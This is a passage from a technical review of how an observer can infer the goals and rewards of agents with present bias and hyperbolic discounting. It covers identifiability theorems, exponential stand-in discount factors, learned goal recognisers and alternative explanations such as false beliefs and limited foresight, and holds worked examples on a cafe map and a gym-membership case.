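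The proof uses rewards that the observer can't tell apart. We can give every state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. An agent with discount factor γ behaves as before, because the additions cancel along any route except for a constant at the start. They don't cancel for an agent with a different discount factor. If the observer assumes 0.90 and the true factor is 0.91, a state with Φ = 1,000 leaves 10 points uncancelled, as much as a doughnut is worth on the cafe map. A larger Φ leaves more, so the uncancelled points can outweigh the real rewards.

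If the observer sees the agent's exact choice probabilities, an error in the softmax parameter α only rescales the inferred rewards, unlike an error in the discounting. But Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in estimating those probabilities can produce a large error in the inferred reward, even when the observer's model is right.

They leave open whether the discounting theorem has a hyperbolic counterpart, but at least part of the argument carries over. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can't rule out the altered rewards, and a hyperbolic agent isn't indifferent to them, because its discount weights don't shrink by a constant factor.

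The theorem is less of a concern for goal recognition because it requires a free choice of reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidates may avoid the problem, and an observer with a short list of destinations has already restricted them. For that observer, a small error in k matters only near a threshold where the predicted route changes. With the cafe worth 24, mistaking a k of 1 for 0.9 changes none of the predicted routes, while mistaking 0.9 for 0.85 turns a predicted lapse into a predicted trip to the cafe.

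### An exponential factor that can stand in for a hyperbolic one

A well-chosen exponential discount factor might be an adequate substitute when hyperbolic planning is awkward to compute. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) look for such a factor in a setting where an AI program nudges a person towards a goal, as an app might encourage daily physical therapy. The person can end up at the goal, worth 1, or at a nearer distraction worth less, such as watching television. At each step, the program can intervene to make the person more far-sighted for that step. The program is given the goal, but it has to forecast where the person will end up, as an observer does.

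Missing a needed intervention is the worse mistake, so the stand-in should never predict the goal when the person prefers the distraction. Let the distraction, worth r, be at delay t and the goal at delay t + Δ. The hyperbolic person prefers the distraction if r is at least (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + Δ)), and the exponential stand-in does if r is at least γ^Δ. The stand-in is therefore safe if

γ ≤ [(1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + Δ))]^(1/Δ).

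This limit is lowest, at 1/(1 + k), when the distraction is immediate and the goal is one step beyond it. A program can therefore use 1/(1 + k) safely at every distance without a map. Moore and colleagues prove that a program using this factor never misses a needed intervention if moves are deterministic, steps carry no penalty, the person makes no slips, and the program assumes that intervening removes all discounting.

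Economists have often used exp(−k) instead. This factor comes from treating a discount weight as the probability that a reward survives the wait. If the risk of loss per step is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average survival probability after t steps is 1/(1 + kt). Replacing that distribution with its mean gives a per-step factor of exp(−k). This factor is also safe, but it is always lower than 1/(1 + k), so it causes more unnecessary interventions.

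At the junction on the cafe map, with k = 1, the price of safety is high.

| Model of the agent | γ | Predicts the doughnut if the cafe is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | – | 25 |
| Exponential, fitted to this junction | 0.74 | 25 |
| Exponential, 1/(1 + k) | 0.50 | 80 |
| Exponential, exp(−k) | 0.37 | 201 |

A discount factor γ of 0.74, fitted to the choice at the junction, gives the right answer at the junction, but the factor fitted to the choice at the start between D1 and the cafe is 0.84. The reversal comes from the difference between these two factors, and no single γ can reproduce it.

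A discount factor that is safe for nudging can also mislead an observer who infers tastes from behaviour. If the agent walks past the doughnut, an observer using γ = 0.5 concludes that the cafe is worth more than 80, when the walk shows only that it is worth more than 25. If the agent takes the junction road and then enters D2, the same observer infers a value above 160 from the first move and below 80 from the second. Moore and colleagues suggest looking for a suitable exponential factor for inverse reinforcement learning, but none exists for this map.

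In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a program missed fewer needed interventions and earned more with the fixed discount factor 1/(1 + k) than with the hyperbolic model, although the hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately. The hyperbolic model also took several orders of magnitude more computation. The simulations used 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states and simulated people with values of k between 0.1 and 5. The program was given k and had 100 episodes to learn where each action leads. Unneeded interventions occurred at a rate of 0.8 when the program always intervened, compared with 0.075 when it used the fixed factor exp(−k) and less when it used 1/(1 + k). Raising the fixed factor by 0.2 made the program miss more needed interventions.

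The fixed factor's advantage over one learned from data was largest when the goal was near and shrank as the goal moved further away. This is because, under the formula, the highest safe γ rises with distance, so 1/(1 + k) becomes lower than it needs to be. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from 1/(1 + k) and adjusting it as data come in.

The result is weak evidence against hyperbolic models in goal recognition. Once the program was given the true map, the hyperbolic model did as well as a program with full information, and an observer in goal recognition usually has the map. The scoring also favoured a model that predicts lapses, because the program lost 2 points relative to the goal when a person went to the distraction but only 0.1 when it intervened, and every episode began where the best policy was to intervene. Moore and colleagues didn't include preference reversal or replanning,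 where a fixed discount factor is weakest.

Their hyperbolic values also have a smaller technical problem. They compute these values by solving the planning problem for many exponential discount factors and averaging the results. This is exact for a single fixed plan, but the average can be too high when different factors favour different plans. For the first step towards the junction, with the cafe at 24 and k = 1, averaging gives 3.17, while the best plan is worth 3.

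### Inferring impatience while sharing the controls

The stand-in requires k, which Moore and colleagues would estimate with a questionnaire. A machine working with a person can infer k from their disagreements. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies "centaurs", teams of a human and an AI that act as one. In its example, a person asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, on a variant of the map used by Evans and colleagues. At each step, the car proposes a move, and the person either allows it or takes over, which requires some effort. The person, who discounts hyperbolically, takes over if they value their own best move above the car's by more than the effort required.

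The car is given the person's preferences but not k or the cost of taking over. It starts with 2,000 combinations of these two values, computes in advance when each would lead the person to take over, and discards those that the person's responses contradict.

In simulation, the person's behaviour was inconsistent when k was 2.0 or more: left alone, they set out for the vegan restaurant and stopped for a doughnut. At 0.5 or below, they went straight to the restaurant, as an exponential discounter would. (On the simplified cafe map, the switch comes at 0.875, so these limits depend on the layout and the rewards.) Çelikok and colleagues show the results for k = 7.5, where the outcome depends on the cost of taking over:

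- At 0.2 or less, the person overrules the car whenever they disagree, and it can't keep them from the doughnut.
- From 0.21 to 0.4, the person refuses the direct route but accepts a detour, two steps longer, that avoids the doughnut shop.
- Above 0.4, the person lets the car take the direct route past the doughnut shop.

In the middle case, the car first tries the direct route, and the person takes over. The car then revises its beliefs and takes the detour on later trips. A car that assumed exponential discounting would have no reason to propose the detour, since the direct route is shorter.

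The car doesn't need to find k precisely, because many values lead to the same responses. Çelikok and colleagues count only six classes of behaviour among all the combinations. The car also has an advantage over an ordinary observer, because it can propose a move and see whether the person objects. The people were simulated and the car's candidates included the correct one, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a person who discounts in some other way.

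### Learning behaviour from examples

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two ways to make an observer's model of the agent more accurate. One is to add detail by hand, as Evans and colleagues do with hyperbolic discounting. The other is to learn the model from data, which requires no discount function.

*GRAIL* applies the second approach to goal recognition. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy to imitate examples of agents pursuing that goal. To infer a new agent's goal, it compares the agent's observed actions with what each policy would have done and picks the goal with the smallest average squared difference. Recognition is fast because it requires no planning.

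In the grid tests with habitual routes, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score of 1 after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. The recogniser trained on optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5. F1 combines missed and false identifications into one measure.

The habit was a preference between equally short routes, not present bias. The agent never gave up a goal or ended up somewhere it hadn't planned to go.

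A second test had the agent make pointless turns before every move. The advantage was smaller here and depended on the number of goals:

| Goals | Share of path seen | Trained on optimal behaviour | GRAIL, range of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.53–0.80 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42–0.47 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.77–0.84 |

Neither GRAIL nor the baseline was consistently better when agents behaved optimally. With six goals and 10% of the path observed, the baseline scored 0.51 and the versions of GRAIL scored between 0.37 and 0.58.

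*GRAIL* used a modest number of examples, seven per goal on the grid and 150 per goal for a simulated robot arm. With a present-biased agent, it is hard to get examples of every goal and to know which goal each example belongs to. If the cafe is worth between 20 and 25, a naive agent with k = 1 never reaches it on the earlier map, so there are no completed trips to the cafe to learn from. If the observer labelled each walk by where it ended, GRAIL could learn that an agent on the junction road usually ends up at D2, and could predict the reached goal without any theory of temptation. But it would treat every such walk as an attempt to get doughnuts. To recognise the intended goal, the observer would have to ask the agents where they meant to go.

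Learned behaviour is also specific to the environment where the observer collected it. If D2 closes, an observer who knows k and the value of the cafe can predict that the agent will now continue to the cafe. GRAIL has no examples of the agent doing this, and it assumes a fixed environment and a fixed list of goals.

*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) removes one of these restrictions. It trains a single diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to produce whole paths to any given location. For each candidate goal, the model generates a path that fits the movements seen so far, and Bayes' rule converts how well the paths fit into probabilities for the goals. The list of goals can change without retraining, and the agent need not move optimally. In tests on simulated robots, pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts, the method kept several goals as candidates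 while the path was still ambiguous, whereas other recognisers settled on one too early.

The model still learns from paths labelled with their goals and recorded in the environment where the observer will use it. If a doughnut shop opens halfway along a familiar route, the observer can add it to the list of goals at once. But the training paths only show people walking past that spot, so the model can't predict who will now stop there.

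## What observed behaviour cannot settle about the goal

Suppose an observer knows an agent's discount function, its type and how carefully it chooses, and has watched long enough to know the probability of every action in every position. Only the reward function is unknown. In their 2025 paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that many different reward functions would produce the same behaviour, and that a more patient agent would act differently under some of them than under others.

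### An investment or a temptation

A single fork is enough to show the problem.

```
start --stay--> 4 now, end
start --go----> e now, then v one step later, end
```

For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, going is worth e + v/2. Suppose the observer knows that staying pays 4 and works out from the agent's choices that going is worth 5 to it. (With α = 1, such an agent goes 73% of the time.) Any e and v with e + v/2 = 5 fit, including these two pairs:

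| | e | v | Value with k = 1 | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, as an investment | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Go, as a temptation | 10 | −10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay | – | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The investment might be an evening of music practice, and the temptation a party followed by a hangover. The hyperbolic agent goes to both equally often. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9, or an agent that doesn't discount at all, would go to the practice but not the party. The observer therefore can't tell from how often the hyperbolic agent goes whether its underlying preference is to go or to stay away.

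Watching the agent for longer doesn't help an observer choose between the two explanations. Both give every action the same probability, so updating by Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. An observer who starts out thinking the investment explanation is three times as likely will still think so after a million choices.

Softmax choice makes the observer's task easier here. If the agent always took its best option, the observer would learn only that e + v/2 is more than 4.

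### What a softmax agent's behaviour determines

Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The discount function, the agent's type, α and the map are all part of the model. In their terms, a model determines the reward up to a set of transformations if two reward functions give the same policy exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. The set then describes everything about the reward that the behaviour cannot determine. This approach comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

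Doubling every reward, for example, does not change what an agent does if it always takes a best action, so doubling belongs to the set for that model. The set for a softmax agent with a known α excludes doubling, because it would make that agent's choices more consistent.

Under softmax choice, adding the same number to the value of every action in a state multiplies every term exp(α · Q(s, a)) by the same factor, which cancels out. No other change to the values leaves the probabilities alone. The observer can therefore recover the gaps between the values of the actions in each state, but not their overall level. This leaves one free number for each state, Φ(s):

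Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s).

Two reward functions whose action values are related in this way differ by potential shaping. For an exponential agent, there is a simple formula for the rewards themselves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The same change to the rewards made small errors in γ so harmful in the previous section. If one state has Φ = 30 and all others have 0, the agent gets 30γ more for entering that state and 30 less for leaving it, and no other reward changes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, for exponential agents, this is essentially the only ambiguity. The ambiguity comes from the model of the agent, so a better estimation method can't remove it.

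Skalse and Abate prove similar results for present-biased agents. They call two reward functions related by naive potential shaping if the equation for Q₂ holds for the values that a naive agent computes, which assume that it will follow its current best plan. For sophisticated potential shaping, the equation must hold for the values that a sophisticated agent computes, which allow for what it will actually do. Their main theorems assume that the environment is episodic, meaning that every journey ends within a fixed number of steps:

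- A sophisticated softmax agent's policy determines the reward up to sophisticated potential shaping (Theorem 6).
- A naive softmax agent's policy determines the reward up to naive potential shaping (Theorem 7).

Theorem 5 also shows that a suitable reward function exists for every choice of Φ, so hyperbolic discounting leaves one free number per state, just as exponential discounting does.

### Working backward through the gym example

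There is no general formula for the new rewards when the agent is naive or sophisticated. Skalse and Abate construct them by backward induction, starting with the states where the episode ends. This can be done by hand for their gym example, where the rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. For the naive agent with k = 1, let Φ be 30 in the last state, where the agent enjoys the benefits, and 0 in the other two.

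1. In the last state, the reward falls from 30 to 0. The agent has no choice to make there, so its behaviour is the same.
2. At the gym, exercising was worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and it has to stay at −1. Nothing of value follows it any more, so the reward for exercising must itself be −1.
3. At the outset, buying was worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. With the new rewards, the best plan after buying is to go home, which adds nothing. Buying must therefore bring a reward of 1.

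The other agents need different changes for the same Φ:

| Rewards | Buy | Exercise | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Same behaviour, naive agent with k = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Same behaviour, sophisticated agent with k = 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Same behaviour, exponential agent with γ = 0.9 | −1 | 11 | 0 |

For the naive agent, changing the last state also changed the reward for buying, two steps earlier. An exponential agent's value for a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so a change to the reward for entering a state can cancel a change to the reward for leaving it. A naive agent weights exercise by 1/2 and the benefits by 1/3 at the outset, but by 1 and 1/2 once at the gym, so a correction that cancels the change at the gym doesn't cancel it at the outset. The sophisticated agent's reward for buying stays at −1 because it always expected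 to go home.

The naive agent's new rewards are those of someone who likes having a membership and mildly dislikes exercise. This person would buy a membership and skip sessions with exactly the same probabilities as someone who badly wants to be fit.

Without further assumptions, the observer can't even rule out that the agent cares only about its next step. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for an exponential agent, the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. Something similar works for naive and sophisticated agents. The observer can give the best action in each state a reward of 0, and every other action a negative reward equal to the amount by which its value falls short of the best action's. The best plan from any state is then worth 0, so each action is worth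 just its own reward.

### Predicting what a more patient agent would do

All the reward functions that fit the behaviour predict the same choices for this agent on this map, but they can predict different choices for an agent with another discount function.

Skalse and Abate prove this by adding a reward x for entering some state and subtracting x/d₁(1) for leaving it, where d₁ is the observed agent's discount function. For an agent deciding whether to enter, the total change is x − d₁(1) · x/d₁(1) = 0. An agent with discount function d₂ would instead see a change of

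x · (1 − d₂(1)/d₁(1)).

Setting x = 10 and d₁(1) = 1/2 at the fork adds 10 on entry and subtracts 20 on leaving. This turns the investment (0, 10) into the temptation (10, −10). For the exponential agent with γ = 0.9, the value of going falls from 9 to 1, since 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8.

Their Theorem 9 applies to any episodic environment with at least one controllable state. A controllable state is one where the journey hasn't ended and which the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action, such as the junction on the cafe map. The theorem also requires the two discount functions to differ in d(1)/d(0), the weight of a reward one step away relative to an immediate one. Since d(0) is always 1, this ratio is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic agent and γ for an exponential one. Under these conditions, for any true reward function there is another that gives the observed agent the same policy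 but gives the second agent a different one. If the second agent discounts exponentially, choosing a large enough x makes its best policy differ too.

If the two ratios are equal, the changes cancel for both agents. With k = 1, this happens at γ = 1/2, the exponential factor that Moore and colleagues recommend as a safe stand-in. Both agents then value the investment and the temptation at 5 each. But the two discount functions differ at longer delays. The hyperbolic agent is indifferent between 5 now and 15 two steps later, while the exponential agent values the 15 at only 3.75. The exponential agent stays if going brings 15 after two steps but goes if it brings 5 at once.

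Theorem 8 covers such cases. It requires only that the discount functions differ at some delay that is a possible journey length for the given number of states. But it guarantees only that the problem occurs in at least one episodic environment, whereas Theorem 9 guarantees that it occurs in nearly all of them.

Both theorems concern agents with different discount functions, but a change of type alone can also make behaviour impossible to predict. Suppose the naive gym member learns to foresee giving in and becomes sophisticated, with k still at 1. They stop buying memberships if they have the original rewards, but keep buying them if their rewards make buying pleasant in itself. An observer who saw only the naive behaviour can't tell which will happen.

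The theorems show that a misleading reward function exists, but not how plausible it is. Most observers would find a reward of 11 for exercising and 0 for being fit odd. An observer with good prior knowledge may be able to dismiss most of the alternatives, but doing so requires evidence other than the behaviour.

### Which goals the observer can still recognise

This ambiguity does not affect predictions of where the agent will end up on that map, because every reward function that fits the observed behaviour gives the same policy.

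Observed behaviour may not identify the goal a naive agent is aiming for. With the original rewards, the gym member buys in order to exercise and get fit. With the altered rewards, the member plans to buy and go home. The actions and their probabilities are identical in both cases, so even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't reveal which plan the agent had in mind.

In practice, goal recognition avoids much of this problem because the observer starts with a short list of goals and knows roughly the rewards each implies. Two such goals are indistinguishable only if they give the same action probabilities everywhere the agent goes. In the corridor with a goal at each end, an agent seeking A and one seeking B eventually walk in opposite directions, so the observer can always tell them apart.

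Even when the observer doesn't know how much each goal is worth, it helps to know where the rewards are. On the cafe map, suppose the observer knows that the agent gets a reward only on arrival and that both doughnut shops are equally good. Let D be the value of a doughnut and C the value of the cafe, with k = 1. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is α times the gap in their values, so the observer can measure two gaps:

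- at the junction, the doughnut is worth 0.2 more than the cafe: D/2 − C/5 = 1/5;
- at the start, the long road to the cafe is worth about 0.17 more than D1: C/9 − D/4 = 1/6.

The only solution is D = 10 and C = 24. The agent's behaviour was enough to determine both values because the observer had ruled out rewards anywhere else. But the calculation needs precise probabilities. If the observer misjudges the gap at the start by 0.01, the estimate of C moves by 0.9.

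Economists often get a unique answer by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives the example of an outside option with an immediate reward of zero. This assumption also works for naive and sophisticated agents in episodic environments. The observer can work backward from the end of the episode, using the known reward to fix the level of the values in each state and the measured gaps between action values to recover the other rewards.

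The observer needs a known reward in every state. In the gym example, going home is worth 0 under both the original and the altered rewards, so knowing that value doesn't help the observer tell them apart. The observer would also have to know what the benefits of exercise are worth. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

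### Choices made in advance

Watching the same agent in several environments can also narrow down its rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments are enough to identify the reward of an agent that discounts exponentially, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

For a hyperbolic agent, the second environment can be the same choice made earlier. Suppose the agent must commit to a branch one step before it reaches the fork. Every reward is then one step further away.

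| | Go | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 10/3 = 3.33 | 4/2 = 2 | Go |
| Temptation | 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 | 4/2 = 2 | Stay |

The agent now behaves differently in the two cases, and the observer can solve for e and v from the gaps measured with and without notice.

The further in advance the agent chooses, the closer its choice comes to its underlying preference. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate prove that if one policy earns more total reward than another without discounting, a hyperbolic agent prefers that policy whenever the choice is far enough in the future. One step is enough at the fork, but other environments may require many more, because timing can outweigh a small difference in total reward until the delay is long.

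This test works only if deciding in advance has no reward of its own. Buying a gym membership may be an advance decision to exercise, but under the altered rewards, the agent buys it because it enjoys the purchase itself.

### When the observer wants to help

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier and longer treatment of exponential agents, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between using inferred rewards to imitate an agent and using them to understand what it wants. Any reward function that reproduces the behaviour is enough for imitation, but the choice among those functions matters when the aim is to help someone by a more patient standard than their own.

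Suppose a program can block the agent from going at the fork, and counts the agent's rewards without discounting. Blocking gains 4 if going is a temptation and loses 6 if it is an investment, so the program should block only if the probability of a temptation is above 60%. The agent's unrestricted choices at the fork can't change that probability, so the decision depends entirely on the program's prior.

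Moore et al. and Çelikok et al. avoid this difficulty by giving their programs the goal or the person's preferences. A program that had to infer these by watching the person would need other information, such as a choice made in advance or the answer to a direct question.

### Resolute agents and journeys without a limit

Skalse and Abate leave open exactly what a resolute agent's behaviour determines. The agent's choice in a state can depend on how long it has been travelling, even though the reward for an action can't. If Φ has to vary with time, there may be no reward function that produces the required values, and backward induction fails.

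A resolute agent may leave less ambiguity than the other types. If it reaches the fork after one step of walking, it weighs its options as in the table of advance choices, so it goes for the investment and avoids the temptation. If it starts at the fork, it goes for the temptation too. An observer who sees both behaviours can therefore separate the two explanations.

The same calculation suggests that Theorem 9 needs an extra condition for resolute agents, although Skalse and Abate state it for all three types. The added x and the subtracted x/d(1) cancel only if the agent chooses at the start of its journey. In their example, a resolute agent may reach a fork either at once or after two steps. Its choices in these two cases together determine how an exponential agent would choose there, so no misleading reward function exists. Theorem 8 isn't affected, because the environment in its proof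 puts the choice at the start.

Letting rewards vary with time would remove the obstacle to backward induction but add unknowns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses softmax agents that act for a fixed number of steps under such rewards but do not discount hyperbolically. Their behaviour determines the rewards up to potential shaping with a separate potential function Φ for each step, except for the rewards for things the agents never do.

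The resolute case matters especially for artificial agents. *Decoupling Time and Risk* trains game-playing programs that discount hyperbolically but stay consistent over time, by giving them the step count and adjusting their weights during the game. The paper compares them on 50 Atari games with a version that also saw the step count but didn't adjust its weights. They beat that version in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%. If developers adopt such programs, observers will encounter hyperbolic agents for which no counterparts to Theorems 6 and 7 exist.

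The other open case is a journey with no fixed limit on its length. If an agent keeps flipping a coin until it lands heads, the journey is certain to end, but there is no fixed last step from which to work backward. Skalse and Abate extend several of their results about the existence of policies to such environments, but not their results about what behaviour determines. If a journey might never end, its value may not even be finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … to a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, and this sum grows without limit.

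The theorems also don't cover the grids common in goal recognition, because an agent can step back and forth forever. They do apply if the grid has a time limit and the state includes the clock. The reward for each square at each time is then a separate free parameter, unless the observer assumes that rewards don't depend on the clock.

Recent work has done little to close these gaps. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of agents that are not fully rational.

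## Telling present bias from other explanations

Several reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour even when the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts, and usually the observer doesn't know this. The observer sees the agent walk to the junction and turn into D2, and has to decide whether temptation is the reason. If the agent was tempted, it prefers the cafe and will give in again whenever it passes close enough to a doughnut shop. If it chose D2 because it thought D1 was closed, it may like doughnuts best, and will go to D1 as soon as it learns that the shop is open.

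### Other ways to end up at D2

An exponential discounter that prefers the cafe can turn into D2 by mistake. With an error rate of 5%, this happens on about one walk in twenty, so noise could reasonably explain a single visit but not ten in a row. If noise were the cause, the agent would also make other mistakes, such as occasionally walking down the long road.

False beliefs are harder to rule out by observing the agent for longer. An agent that wrongly thinks D1 is closed may go to D2 every day, because its route never passes D1 and so it never finds out that D1 is open. The observer can test this explanation by telling the agent that D1 is open. In the experiments of Evans and colleagues, false beliefs ranked above present bias as an explanation of the lapse, both in the model's results and in the participants' ratings.

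A taste for variety makes today's choice depend on earlier ones. Someone who ate at the cafe on Monday and Tuesday may want a doughnut on Wednesday. On this map, though, D1 sells the same doughnut one step sooner, so a taste for variety explains choosing D2 only if the agent is also tired of D1 or of the road to it. Several days of walks help distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that likes variety will alternate while a naive agent goes to D2 every time.

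Short foresight makes different predictions from present bias, though the two seem similar. Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all and ignores everything more than h steps away. If h is at least 7, it sees the cafe from the start and keeps it in view all the way. If h is between 4 and 6, it sees only doughnuts from the start. If it then takes the junction road to get one, it sees the cafe at the junction and goes there instead, which is the opposite of a lapse. If h is 3, it goes to D1. The agent can end up at D2 only if h is 1 or 2, and it would get there by wandering.

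A fixed planning horizon can't explain why the agent sets out for the cafe and then gives up, because a cafe within the horizon stays within it as the agent gets closer. The horizon would have to shrink along the way, from at least seven steps at the start to at most three at the junction.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

There is some evidence that people's foresight changes from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function for each person and several planners that look different distances ahead. On the crossing task, the planners add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate for anything later. Another component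 sets each planner's weight in each situation.

They tested how often the model's most probable action was the one that the person took, using episodes they had set aside.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
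| Imitation without a reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Limiting foresight improves the predictions. Letting the limit vary improves them further and accounts for about 30% of the total gain over the standard method on the crossing task and about half on the highway.

This is evidence against unlimited foresight, but it is weak evidence about present bias, because none of the models compared discounts hyperbolically. A model that imitates people predicts their actions better than every model that infers rewards. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision predicts better than those models too, and it also scores 0.794.

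The inferred depth measures only indirectly how far ahead someone looks. Kim and colleagues point out that if the learned estimates of later rewards were exact, planners of every depth would on average rank the actions the same way. The depth therefore measures how much a planner relies on those estimates. On the highway, the inferred change in depth near another vehicle also varied considerably between training runs.

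Near vehicles, the shallower planners gained weight on the crossing task, while the deeper ones gained weight on the highway. Both tasks involve danger over a few seconds, so they don't show whether foresight shrinks near something tempting, such as a doughnut shop. An observer who uses this explanation for D2 has to assume that it does.

### Patience that varies at random

An agent with consistent preferences can also abandon a plan because it has become less patient. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) model borrowers who draw a new discount factor each period. The factor determines how much the future counts relative to that period, and a reward several periods away is weighted by the product of the factors in between.

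In the gym example, suppose the factor is 1 on a patient day and 1/2 on an impatient one. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30 = 14 on a patient day and −16 + 15 = −1 on an impatient one, so the agent exercises only on patient days.

Now suppose that the agent is patient on only a quarter of days and knows this. Even on an impatient day, joining is worth −1 + ½ · (¼ · 14) = 0.75, so the agent joins. It then goes home three times out of four, so an observer would see someone who pays for a membership and usually skips the exercise, just as a naive agent does. But this agent has made no mistake, since it planned all along to exercise only if it felt patient on the day.

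The agent in the model may also be wrong about how often it will be patient. Suppose it draws the low factor, βδ, every time but is certain that all later factors will be the high one, δ. Its weights are then 1, βδ, βδ², and so on, the same as a quasi-hyperbolic discounter's, and it expects its later selves to be free of the bias. Naive present bias is therefore a limiting case of this model. At that limit the two descriptions predict the same choices, so behaviour cannot distinguish them.

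Economists have associated naive present bias with loans that reward early repayment but penalise borrowers who put it off. Chatterjee and Garrett find that competing lenders also penalise early spending when borrowers have random discount factors, even if the borrowers predict their own patience correctly. Such contracts are therefore weaker evidence of present bias than they seemed.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from planning flaws

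Each of these explanations combines a set of preferences with a way of planning. There are many more combinations, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't identify the right one from behaviour alone. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. An explanation is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy.

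For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. For example, a planner could ignore the rewards and always return that policy. Three explanations of this kind fit an agent that walks to D2:

- The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that leads to D2.
- The agent gets a reward for every turn it takes and none for any other, and it plans perfectly.
- The agent dislikes every turn it takes, and always picks the action it likes least.

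More observations don't help tell the explanations apart, because each one can fit whatever the agent does in any situation. This problem is more serious than the ambiguity under a known discount function, where the planner is fixed.

Preferring simpler explanations gives little reason to reject the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also specify the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. The shortest explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines of code to that description, so all three are close to the minimum length.

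A realistic explanation has to include more, such as how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. The paper supports this with qualitative arguments, not a proof. Reversing both the goal and the planning in a realistic explanation also adds only a few lines. The resulting agent wants the opposite and plans to get what it doesn't want, so it behaves exactly the same.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They matter most for someone who wants to act on the inferred preferences. If every reward function remains possible, then for any course of action, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

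Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough, and that data can settle the rest. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation.

Goal recognition can rest on three fairly modest assumptions: rewards come from the places the agent reaches, they stay the same when the agent has to wait longer for them, and the agent tends to choose what it values more. The first assumption rules out rewards for individual turns. The last rules out an agent that picks what it likes least, and also an agent that wants nothing, which would have no reason to take the same route every day. None of these assumptions specifies the shape of the discount function, so the observer can still learn it from behaviour.

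The assumptions can be wrong. Someone who enjoys the walk to the junction, or who likes owning a gym membership, gets rewards from something other than reaching the goal.

### How well hyperbolic discounting describes people

An observer also needs a prior probability for present bias. The usual evidence comes from choices between sums of money, which typically follow a hyperbolic pattern. Part of this pattern may have nothing to do with time, since *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) finds nearly the same pattern in tasks where nobody has to wait.

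In one experiment, 500 people valued delayed payments and also payments that "shrink". For example, a participant might value 50 dollars that shrinks 12 times, by 4% each time, and is paid immediately. The correct answer is 50 · 0.96¹² ≈ 30.64 dollars, however the participant feels about waiting. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and greatly overvalued those that shrank many times. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers gives β = 0.85, which looks like clear evidence of present bias and is within the range of about 0.5 to 0.9 from the field studies mentioned earlier.

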